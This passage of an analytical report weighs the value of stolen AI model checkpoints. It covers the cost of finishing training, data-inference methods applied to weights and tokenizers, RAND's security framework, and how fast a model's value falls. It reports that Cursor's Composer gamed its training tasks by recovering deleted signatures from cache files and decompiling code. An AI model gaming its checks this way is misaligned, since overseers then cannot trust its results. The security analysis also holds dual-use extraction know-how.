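Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, which makes it much less useful on an early checkpoint.

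DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate. It trained for 10,400 steps, answering 32 questions 16 times each at every step, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read.

R1 itself took more steps to train. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on a larger set of answers that included ordinary writing, and applied reinforcement learning again with rewards for helpfulness and safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this pipeline the de facto reference implementation for training reasoning models.

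DeepSeek also replaced much of the human judgement that preference training once needed. To train its helpfulness reward model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Its safety reward model used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Someone without a staff of annotators could use an open model as the judge in the same way. But the results depend on the quality of the judge. When DeepSeek trained for too long against the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

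### What DeepSeek's $294,000 covers

DeepSeek reported that this work cost $294,000 in total, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 GPU.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The two training runs used 512 GPUs for less than 12 days combined. The largest cost left out of the total is training the base model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts DeepSeek-V3's training at 2,048 GPUs for 55 days and about $5.6 million, or 19 times as much. The total also omits salaries, failed runs, and earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older GPUs. A thief with a comparable base model would avoid the $5.6 million but would still have to pay for staff and failed runs.

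NVIDIA's experience suggests that the GPU cost was not unusual for its time. The company spent about 140,000 hours on newer H100 GPUs to teach a 253-billion-parameter model scientific reasoning by reinforcement learning. That is about ten days on 576 GPUs and would cost $280,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed. Both projects focused mainly on questions with short, checkable answers, and training a model to do hours of software work costs far more.

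### Shrinking and improving another company's model

NVIDIA had made that 253-billion-parameter model from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without Meta's training data. It used a method called Puzzle, which makes a model cheaper to run by replacing some of its layers:

1. For each layer, engineers create cheaper alternatives. Some leave out attention, and others have a narrower feed-forward part, the block of calculations that follows attention.
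2. Each alternative trains separately to reproduce the output of the original layer, and software records how much quality it loses and how much time and memory it saves.
3. An optimization program picks one version of every layer to keep as much quality as possible within set limits on speed and memory.
4. The assembled model goes through a short period of further training, so that its new parts work well together. Much of this is distillation, in which the smaller model learns to match the original's predictions.

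NVIDIA used 65 billion tokens for distillation and another 88 billion from its own pre-training data. Together these amount to 1 per cent of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta had used. Before any further instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the smaller model matched or beat the finished Llama on most of the tests that *Llama-Nemotron* reports:

| Test | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | NVIDIA's version, 253 billion |
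|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| RULER (long documents) | 73.7 | 83.2 |

Another model in the family shows how much an outsider can add after that. NVIDIA cut Llama 3.3 from 70 billion parameters to 49 billion and trained it on example answers, many of them reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Meta's model had scored 6.7 on the 2025 AIME, while NVIDIA's scored 50.0 after this step and 60.0 after further training on instructions and preferences. As its AIME score rose, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 92.1 to 81.9. A round of reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.2.

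Training a stolen frontier model to imitate another model could limit how capable it becomes. NVIDIA found that training the 253-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's answers could bring it close to R1 but not past it, and that it needed reinforcement learning to go further. NVIDIA also reports that imitation holds a model back most when the base model is better than its teacher, as it would be for a thief with one of the best base models in the world.

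Someone with a finished model can also use it to make replacement data. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA shrank OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters. NVIDIA took prompts from its own public collection and had OpenAI's model write the answers, so the data was close to what that model already produced. After 84 billion tokens of distillation and some reinforcement learning, the smaller model's average score was between 100.8 and 108.2 per cent of the original's, depending on how long users let it reason. It also ran 2.8 times as fast on a single GPU. A thief short of hardware could benefit from a smaller, faster model. A raw base model would be much less suitable for generating the data because it has not yet learned to answer well.

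These cases show what a thief could do under favourable conditions. NVIDIA is among the most skilled companies in the field, and it started from models that their developers had already post-trained. Even so, its largest Llama-based model ran into numerical failures during instruction tuning, and the engineers had to restart with a fresh optimizer state.

### Composer, a new product on Moonshot's base

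Cursor went further beyond its starting point with Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which both build on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor had permission to do this. Moonshot described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The Composer 2 report says that Cursor chose Kimi after comparing it with two other open models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Cursor ignored tests of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. A buyer or thief who judged a base model by its performance as an agent could therefore badly underestimate it.

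After continued pre-training, Cursor trained the model by reinforcement learning on large numbers of coding tasks. Each task ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and one cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. The model used the same tools as in Cursor's product, connected to a copy of the company's servers. Cursor rewarded good communication and coding style as well as working code, and penalized habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

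The table compares Composer 2 with the model it came from. Developers often get different scores for the same model because they give it different tools and instructions, so the table includes Moonshot's own results.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

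The largest gain was on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, which resembles the model's training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems, the gain was 8.6 points by Cursor's measurements but only 0.7 when compared with Moonshot's figure. Cursor's training clearly improved the model for Cursor's product, but the evidence that it greatly improved the model's coding in general is weaker.

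Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started again from the same Kimi checkpoint. By then, reinforcement learning had made Composer good enough to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some of them, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Composer sometimes found shortcuts, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file or decompiling Java code to reconstruct an outside program's interface. Cursor needed monitoring tools to find these problems. An outsider who made tasks as quickly but checked them less carefully could train a model that was good mainly at finding shortcuts through its tests.

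Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6.1 points above Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were among the strongest models available at the time. Cursor had come close to the frontier in coding using another developer's base model and none of that model's training data.

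Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model, but a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation behind it came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor had therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85 per cent. Build Fast with AI (2026) describes the remaining 15 per cent as the computation for Kimi K2 and K2.5, which would mean that Cursor used nearly six times as much as Moonshot. Neither figure separates reinforcement learning from continued pre-training.

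The cost in dollars is less certain. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, estimates that Moonshot spent about $8.8 million on Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor then spent $26 million to $35 million on Composer 2. Even if those figures are off by a factor of two, Cursor spent far more than the $294,000 DeepSeek spent.

Fireworks, which intruders breached in October 2026, generated Composer 2's answers during reinforcement learning. After every training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Anyone could download the original Kimi weights, so Cursor's contribution lay entirely in the changes. A developer who builds on a public base model therefore has to guard files far smaller than the model.

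Cursor has since moved towards training its own models. In May it was already training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computation. SpaceXAI and Cursor made their first joint release in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*), and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Another developer's base model had given Cursor a quick start, but the company preferred to train its own once it had access to enough computing power.

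### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In Cursor's case, the base model accounted for a small part of the total computation. For DeepSeek-R1, the base model accounted for about 95 per cent, and the 147,000 GPU-hours in DeepSeek's cost table made up the rest. In July 2025, xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training, which would make reinforcement learning about half of the total. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than a tenth as much as pre-training.

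| Model | Date | Work done after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5% of GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | Late 2025 | 16% of training days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% of the cost of pre-training |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 75% of computation |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of computation |

The rows use different measures, and the last two include continued pre-training. Cursor is also unusual because it specialised in one field and got its base model from another company. The table therefore can't give a typical share for a frontier model in 2026, but it does show that the share now varies widely. Someone who stole the base model would have obtained the result of about 95 per cent of the computation behind R1, but only 15 per cent of that behind Composer 2.5.

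The share of computation is not the same as the share of ability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) presents a recipe called ScaleRL, which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It found that results follow an S-shaped curve as computation increases. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has since added newer work, gives the formula:

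r_C = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r_C is the success rate after an amount of computation C, r₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

If a developer's model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 80 per cent, and B is 1, spending nine times C_mid brings the model to 74 per cent. A thief with the same base model and recipe would reach 65 per cent by spending a third as much as the developer, and 50 per cent by spending a ninth. Much of the developer's spending goes on the last few points, so a thief who accepts a weaker model can save a lot.

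A worse recipe can lower the ceiling on performance. If the thief's ceiling were 60 per cent, no amount of extra computation would reach the 65 per cent that the better recipe achieved with a third of the developer's budget. The survey identifies longer answers and larger batches as ways to raise the ceiling, though both slow progress at first. ScaleRL's designers tested their recipe in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours and found that the early part of the curve closely predicted the final result. A thief could make the same kind of prediction and abandon a poor recipe before spending much on it. Later research, such as *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), examines how best to scale the computation for generating answers.

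A strong base model also reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. In the ScaleRL experiments, a large mixture-of-experts model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. A thief with a frontier base model would have this advantage over someone starting from a smaller open model.

### Whether the base model already contains the skill

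How much a thief loses by stealing a model before reinforcement learning also depends on what that stage does. Many researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find. On this view, a thief who can check answers well could get much of the finished model's ability by running the base model many times and keeping the answers that pass. For example, if a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

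Cursor, by contrast, concluded that reinforcement learning had increased the range of problems Composer 2 could solve. During training, the success rate of single attempts rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. These measurements cover one model and one kind of work, and continued pre-training had already changed the base model, so they don't establish whether reinforcement learning has this effect in general. Repeated attempts are also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning in long agent tasks, because each attempt can take hours and many tasks have no automatic check that a thief could use to pick the best result.

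For mathematics and short programming problems, the trend toward public methods is the stronger of the two. The data, checking programs and training recipes are available, and open models can supply example reasoning. A capable team could probably finish a stolen base model for a small fraction of the cost of training one. The result might not match the original developer's product, but it would be very capable.

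For long agent tasks, the growth of reinforcement learning matters more. A base model doesn't come with the developer's task environments, graders or records of what users want, and it lacks the skills that the finished model learned from them. Published work is closing part of this gap. Cursor described much of its training system, including an arithmetic shortcut on the GPUs that made reinforcement learning fail after about a hundred steps, so other teams can avoid it. But Cursor did not disclose the training data for Composer 2.5. A thief who took only a base model would have to build training tasks from scratch, while one who also copied the training code and task collections could start much closer to where the developer stopped.

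## What checkpoints and research snapshots disclose

A thief who takes model files without the code can still learn something about how the developer works. The weights of one finished model reveal its design and give hints about its training data. A series of checkpoints also shows what changed during training, and a set of research experiments can show which changes helped.

### What the files show directly

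Anyone with the weight tables and configuration file of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could find that it has 36 layers, 117 billion parameters and 128 experts, four of which process each token. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* lists the same figures. The files also show how precisely the developer stores the parameters. OpenAI used 4.25 bits per parameter in the expert layers, which hold at least 90 per cent of the parameters, according to *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2*. A rival that doubted whether such low precision would work in a model of that size would learn that it does.

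OpenAI published all of this, but rivals can only guess at the design of a closed model. In September 2026 Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discussed rumours about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including the idea that it is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. The weights would show how many separate layers the model has, though the number of passes might appear only in the code. A mid-run checkpoint would reveal a new design months before the model's release.

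A full training state also reveals the developer's settings. Optimizer files usually record the current learning rate, the β values and the strength of weight decay, a slight pull towards zero that the optimizer applies to the weights at each step. The number of averages stored per weight shows whether the developer uses Adam or a single-average method such as Muon. The schedule state gives the step number and often the planned length of the run, so a thief could see when the developer meant to lower the learning rate. The data loader's buffer may also contain a little of the training text.

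Some settings also leave traces in the weights themselves. The article *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Some tokens apparently never occurred in the training data, so weight decay alone would have changed their embeddings. After n steps with learning rate η and weight decay λ, such an embedding shrinks to this share of its original size:

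(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

With DeepSeek's learning rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the common weight decay of 0.1, an unused token's embedding halves in size about every 35,000 steps. A thief who knew or guessed those settings could compare two checkpoints and estimate how many steps separated them. One reader of the article objected that many other factors affect an embedding's size. The estimate also fails if the model uses the same embeddings for input and output tokens, because training then changes the embeddings of unused tokens too.

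### Estimating the data mix from the tokenizer

Developers publish much less about their training data than about their architecture. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The tokenizer can provide more detail about the data.

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The tokenizer file lists these merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the order reveals the make-up of the sample.

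Suppose the sample contains English text and Python code, and English makes up a share α. One pair of characters occurs 10 times per page in English and twice in Python. Another occurs 4 times in English and 8 times in Python. If the program merged the first pair before the second, the first must have been at least as frequent overall:

10α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 8(1 − α)

This holds only if α is at least 0.5. Each merge adds many such conditions, because the merged pair must have been more frequent than every other pair at that point. Hayase and colleagues used a linear program, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that violate these conditions least.

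The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For ten languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. The error was larger, about 1.3 points, for five kinds of source, such as books, code and web pages, because different kinds of English use much the same words. The method needs sample text from every language or kind of source in the mixture. When the samples came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer's training data came from the wider web, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points.

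The method works on commercial tokenizers because a tokenizer is a small file, whatever the model's size. Hayase and colleagues estimated that code made up 63 per cent of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5 per cent for the tokenizer of the first two generations of Claude. They estimated that 39 per cent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English text.

These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. For Meta's first Llama model, the estimate was 23 per cent books, whereas Meta had reported 4.5 per cent for the model itself. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer starts with 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, and gpt-oss's extends GPT-4o's. A thief may learn nothing new from a stolen tokenizer, since many companies publish theirs so that customers can estimate costs. The method can't reveal the mid-training mix either,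 because developers normally fix the tokenizer before pre-training begins.

### Matching data to a moment in training

A thief with two successive checkpoints can study the training data more directly. The simplest test is to run both on samples of different kinds of text. If the loss on mathematics falls sharply between them and the loss on news articles hardly moves, the developer has probably added mathematics. A falling learning rate should lower the loss on most kinds of text at once. With a whole archive, a thief could use such tests to find out when mid-training began and roughly what the developer emphasised in it.

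Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a more precise test. They wanted to help auditors check a developer's account of its training data, and they measured how well a checkpoint W had memorised a document d:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

A positive M means the model predicts the document better than comparable text that was not in its training data. If the average loss is 3.00 on that text and 2.95 on the document, M is 0.05.

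The team trained the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about half a billion tokens. They then measured how strongly each checkpoint had memorised each segment of the data. On average, memorisation of a segment was highest at the checkpoint saved just after training on it, then faded gradually. The same pattern appeared in the EleutherAI Pythia models tested, which had 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Measuring 1 per cent of the documents in each segment was enough for most purposes.

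An owner might use this link between weights and training order to prove that a model is its own. A thief with an archive could use it to check whether a public dataset was in the training data, and when it was used. The test requires text the thief already has, so it can't find licensed archives or private synthetic data that the thief has never seen. Choi and colleagues report the same limitation for auditors, who would not detect undeclared data this way.

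The researchers also tested for undeclared data by measuring how far the weights moved between checkpoints. When they secretly added data to one segment of a GPT-2 run, the distance jumped. A thief could look for similar jumps as signs that the developer had changed something, though the change could be to the learning rate rather than the data.

Nobody has shown that the memorisation test works on a frontier archive. In the earlier hypothetical inventory, the company keeps a checkpoint every 62 billion tokens, more than 100 times the spacing in the GPT-2 experiment. At that spacing, some memorisation would fade before the next save. Larger models memorise more, which would help the thief, but the published experiments stop at 1 billion parameters.

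### Finding a substitute for unknown data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, started with less information. They had a base model, a fine-tuned version of it and a large public collection of text, but no list of suspected training documents. Their method, SELECT, looks for public text that would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

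1. For a classification task, the fine-tuned model gives each public document a label, such as the topic of a news story.
2. A program computes how training on that document would change the base model's weights. To save work, it uses only the last layer.
3. The program compares this change with the real difference between the two models.
4. It picks documents one at a time so that their combined effect points in the right direction, which avoids choosing many documents that are nearly the same.

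If s is the change a document would cause, θ₀ the base model's weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned model's, the document's score is:

score = s · (θ₁ − θ₀)

If the real change in two weights was (3, −1), a document that would change them by (2, 0) scores 6, and one that would change them by (−1, 2) scores −5. Choosing the highest-scoring documents without the fourth step gave 48 per cent accuracy on a test of sorting news stories by topic, compared with 66 per cent for random documents.

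To test the full method, Morris and colleagues trained the base model on 1,000 selected documents, on random documents, and on the real data, then compared the results. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Task | Random text | Selected text | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, 4 topics (accuracy) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics (accuracy) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
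| Film reviews, positive or negative (accuracy) | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Web documents, 3-billion-parameter Llama (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web documents, 1-billion-parameter Llama (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The selected text worked as a substitute for the training data but did not reconstruct it. In the two Llama tests, it was hardly closer to the real data in vocabulary or meaning than random text was. For the smaller Llama, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63. A thief who mainly wants to continue training might not need the original data, since a useful substitute would serve as well.

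Morris and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the optimizer and the number of training steps, both of which a full training state would supply. In their tests, a wrong guess about the optimizer did little harm. A thief with an archive of checkpoints might do better than they did, because related methods benefit from having several checkpoints from the same training run. The team had only the first and last checkpoints, so they blended these to create artificial intermediate ones, but an archive could contain the real ones.

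A different approach is to have the model describe the change. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) explains how to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it differs from the original. The method treats the fine-tuning and the adapter as changes that can be added to the base model in either order. An adapter trained on one set of fine-tuned models can therefore be attached to a different model fine-tuned from the same base.

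Training data is much easier to recover from fine-tuning than from pre-training. Each real dataset in Morris's experiments had 10,000 examples of at most 64 tokens, for a total of at most 640,000 tokens. The 62 billion tokens between two pre-training checkpoints in the inventory are roughly 100,000 times as many. Recovering individual documents from such a large change is probably hopeless, although a thief might identify broad types of data. Post-training data is more exposed because the datasets are smaller and each has a narrower purpose. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) found that snapshots from safety fine-tuning can also help an attacker probe the finished model for weaknesses.

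### Experiments as a record of what worked

Research snapshots can reveal more about methods than the flagship model does, even if none of the snapshots is worth using. Someone who has both models from an ablation can run the same tests on each and measure what the changed ingredient contributed.

Marin attempted the final training phase of its 32-billion-parameter model twice, with several changes between the attempts. A thief with both models could have measured the improvement in programming, but could not have told from the files alone which change was responsible. A thief could learn this from ablations that tested each change separately.

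A finished model also contains no record of the ideas that failed. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 changes to its recipe and adopts 20. A thief with the final model and its configuration file would at best see those 20 among hundreds of ordinary settings, with nothing to show which mattered. The thief would not see the 180 failures, and their researchers might spend months repeating some of them. For example, a rival with only Marin's final weights could easily have tried the mix of scientific papers and Wikipedia that failed to raise test scores in Marin's trial runs.

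Snapshots are much less useful without labels. A change to the architecture is usually visible in the weight tables, but two models that differ only in their training data have files with the same structure. Configuration files and logs record such differences, and they are tiny. If each of the 1,100 experiments in the inventory had a 10-kilobyte configuration file, the whole set would take up 11 megabytes. One copy of the flagship's 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, nearly 200,000 times as much.

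Logs also help a thief avoid false conclusions. Two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights give slightly different scores, so a small gain in a single comparison may be due to chance. Small models' scores on hard tests can also mislead, and the logs would probably show which measure the developer trusted instead.

Experiments at several model sizes can reveal how well the developer's recipe scales. The Chinchilla formula has five constants, so a thief would need at least five models with suitably different sizes and amounts of training data to estimate them, and many more to estimate them well. The thief could then use the formula to estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it. The weights give each model's size, but the thief would have to get the amount of training data from the logs or the training state.

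Published training costs exclude most of this research. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3, for example, omitted earlier research and ablation experiments. RAND contrasts it with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware serves many projects over several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a thief with a well-labelled set of experiments would avoid research spending that the cost of the final run doesn't include.

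### Know-how outside the files

RAND's 2026 report defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights include new architectures, ways of cleaning data, post-training methods and techniques for running models more cheaply. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year.

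A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but a training recipe can exist in code, documents and employees' memories, and a thief needs only one of these versions. RAND considers it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate such knowledge completely. Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call, including the basic idea of attention, which made today's language models possible.

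The 20 experts in RAND's study consistently rated human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted employees and careless conversation, as the most serious threat. RAND therefore bases its five levels of protection for insights on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. In one example, a researcher on a data team needs to know how a training recipe responds to different data. At the middle level of protection, a colleague with access to the recipe prepares a summary that leaves out the techniques.

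Research snapshots fall between RAND's two categories. They are files, so a developer could restrict access to them as it does for the flagship's weights. In practice, researchers need to compare, annotate and share them, and often keep them beside the code and notes that explain them. RAND's definition of insights excludes weights, but RAND acknowledges that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, so it treats protecting the weights as a precondition for protecting insights.

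A thief can run a stolen model immediately, whereas a stolen method helps only someone with the computing power, data and staff to apply it. But that person can use it in every later model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have made every language model they trained more useful.

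### How much the weights reveal on their own

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could question such a model about the company's methods. A reader replied that current frontier models probably weren't trained on such secrets, but that their weights might still reveal some of their training data.

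Recent attempts to have AI models read weights give Banerjee's view some support. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave small neural networks to Claude Opus 5.5 as raw numbers and asked what their developer had trained them to do. Claude recognised structure well. It identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, and in all 15 attempts on small language models it found the component that copies earlier text. In all six attempts, it also picked the sycophantic model from a pair of otherwise similar ones.

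Claude mostly guessed at the training data. Kundu had trained one language model on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters, and Claude answered "English" every time. In the original study, which Kundu was repeating with different networks, GPT-6 Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts. The results conflict, and they come from models with about 7 million parameters, roughly 140,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

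The test was also harder than a thief's task. Kundu withheld the layers that read and write text, and did not let Claude run the language models. A thief would have the whole model and could run it to see which languages it handles well. Morris and colleagues also cite earlier research in which attackers recovered individual training passages by having models generate text. A thief might recover some licensed or private material this way, but would not learn how the developer had selected it or in what proportions it was used.

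Banerjee's argument therefore largely holds for a single file of finished weights. It is much weaker for an archive, where a thief can compare files, and weaker still for labelled experiments. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably taken many of its methods too. The Fireworks breach is only one case, but it is consistent with this, because the intruders reached datasets and access keys as well as incomplete models.

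## What a stolen checkpoint is worth, and to whom

A stolen checkpoint saves a thief some computation and time, and its files may reveal useful methods. But the thief must pay to finish the model, and the result may be worse than the developer's own. A simple formula combines these:

V = S − F − L + T + K

S is what it would cost the thief to train an equally good model from scratch. F is the cost of finishing the stolen one, so S − F is the saving in computation. L is the loss from an imperfect restart, T is the value of having the model sooner, and K is the value of what the thief learns from the files. The formula leaves out the cost of the theft and the risk of getting caught.

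### A run stolen at 60 per cent

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and someone steals a checkpoint when 60 per cent of them are done. The thief has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the thief gets 40 per cent of that speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

At this rate, training from scratch would take 289 days, and completing the stolen run would take 116. The thief could also skip the rest of the main run and start a decay phase lasting a tenth of the full run, which would take 29 days.

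The quick option gives a weaker model because it has had only 70 per cent of the planned training. By the scaling law used earlier for Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model stopped at that point would be about as good as a fully trained model with 310 billion parameters. The table shows how the choice changes with when the theft happens. Costs assume $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its estimate.

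| Share of run completed at theft | Days to complete it | Days saved | Computation saved (S − F) | Llama-sized model after immediate decay is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 29 | $14 million | 110 billion parameters |
| 30% | 203 | 87 | $42 million | 200 billion |
| 60% | 116 | 174 | $83 million | 310 billion |
| 90% | 29 | 260 | $125 million | 405 billion |

The restart loss, L, is the hardest term to estimate. If trial runs, re-warming and a few failures used computation equal to 5 per cent of the run, the thief would lose two weeks and $7 million. A lasting drop in quality would be much more serious. If the 0.02 gap in loss from Ibrahim's replay experiments persisted at the size of Llama 3, the thief would have spent 116 days on a model that a good fresh run could match in 72 days with a quarter of the data. The table's savings are therefore upper estimates.

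K depends on how much training the thief will do later. At $2 per chip-hour, running 10,000 chips costs $175 million a year. A lesson that saved a tenth of that would be worth about $18 million a year, much less than the $83 million of computation in the checkpoint. For a laboratory with 100,000 chips, the same lesson would be worth $175 million a year, while the computation would still be worth $83 million.

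### How fast the value falls

Weights don't wear out, but replacing them gets cheaper as developers find methods that need less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to the computation used in training, F:

C = k ln F + b

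Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the members of each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

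At that rate, past training computation loses half its value in about 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). The estimated rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, depending on which Llama family they used to estimate k. When they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, their central estimate was ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most efficient models to reach each level of capability and finds that algorithmic efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold a year, against about threefold in older work. One reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok models, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The next table shows what each rate would mean for the thief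 who needs 116 days to complete the run.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time for the value to halve | Value left after 116 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 71% |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 57% |
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 50% |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 42% |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 27% |

Better methods also help people who steal nothing. Suppose everyone can use them as they appear, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. Someone who waits t days and then trains from scratch, on a cluster that would need T₀ days today, finishes after:

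t + T₀ × 6^(−t/365)

With 10,000 chips, the best plan is to wait about ten weeks, and the model is ready after 275 days. With fewer chips, waiting makes a much larger difference.

| Chips | From scratch, starting now | From scratch, after the best wait | Completing the stolen run | Going straight to decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
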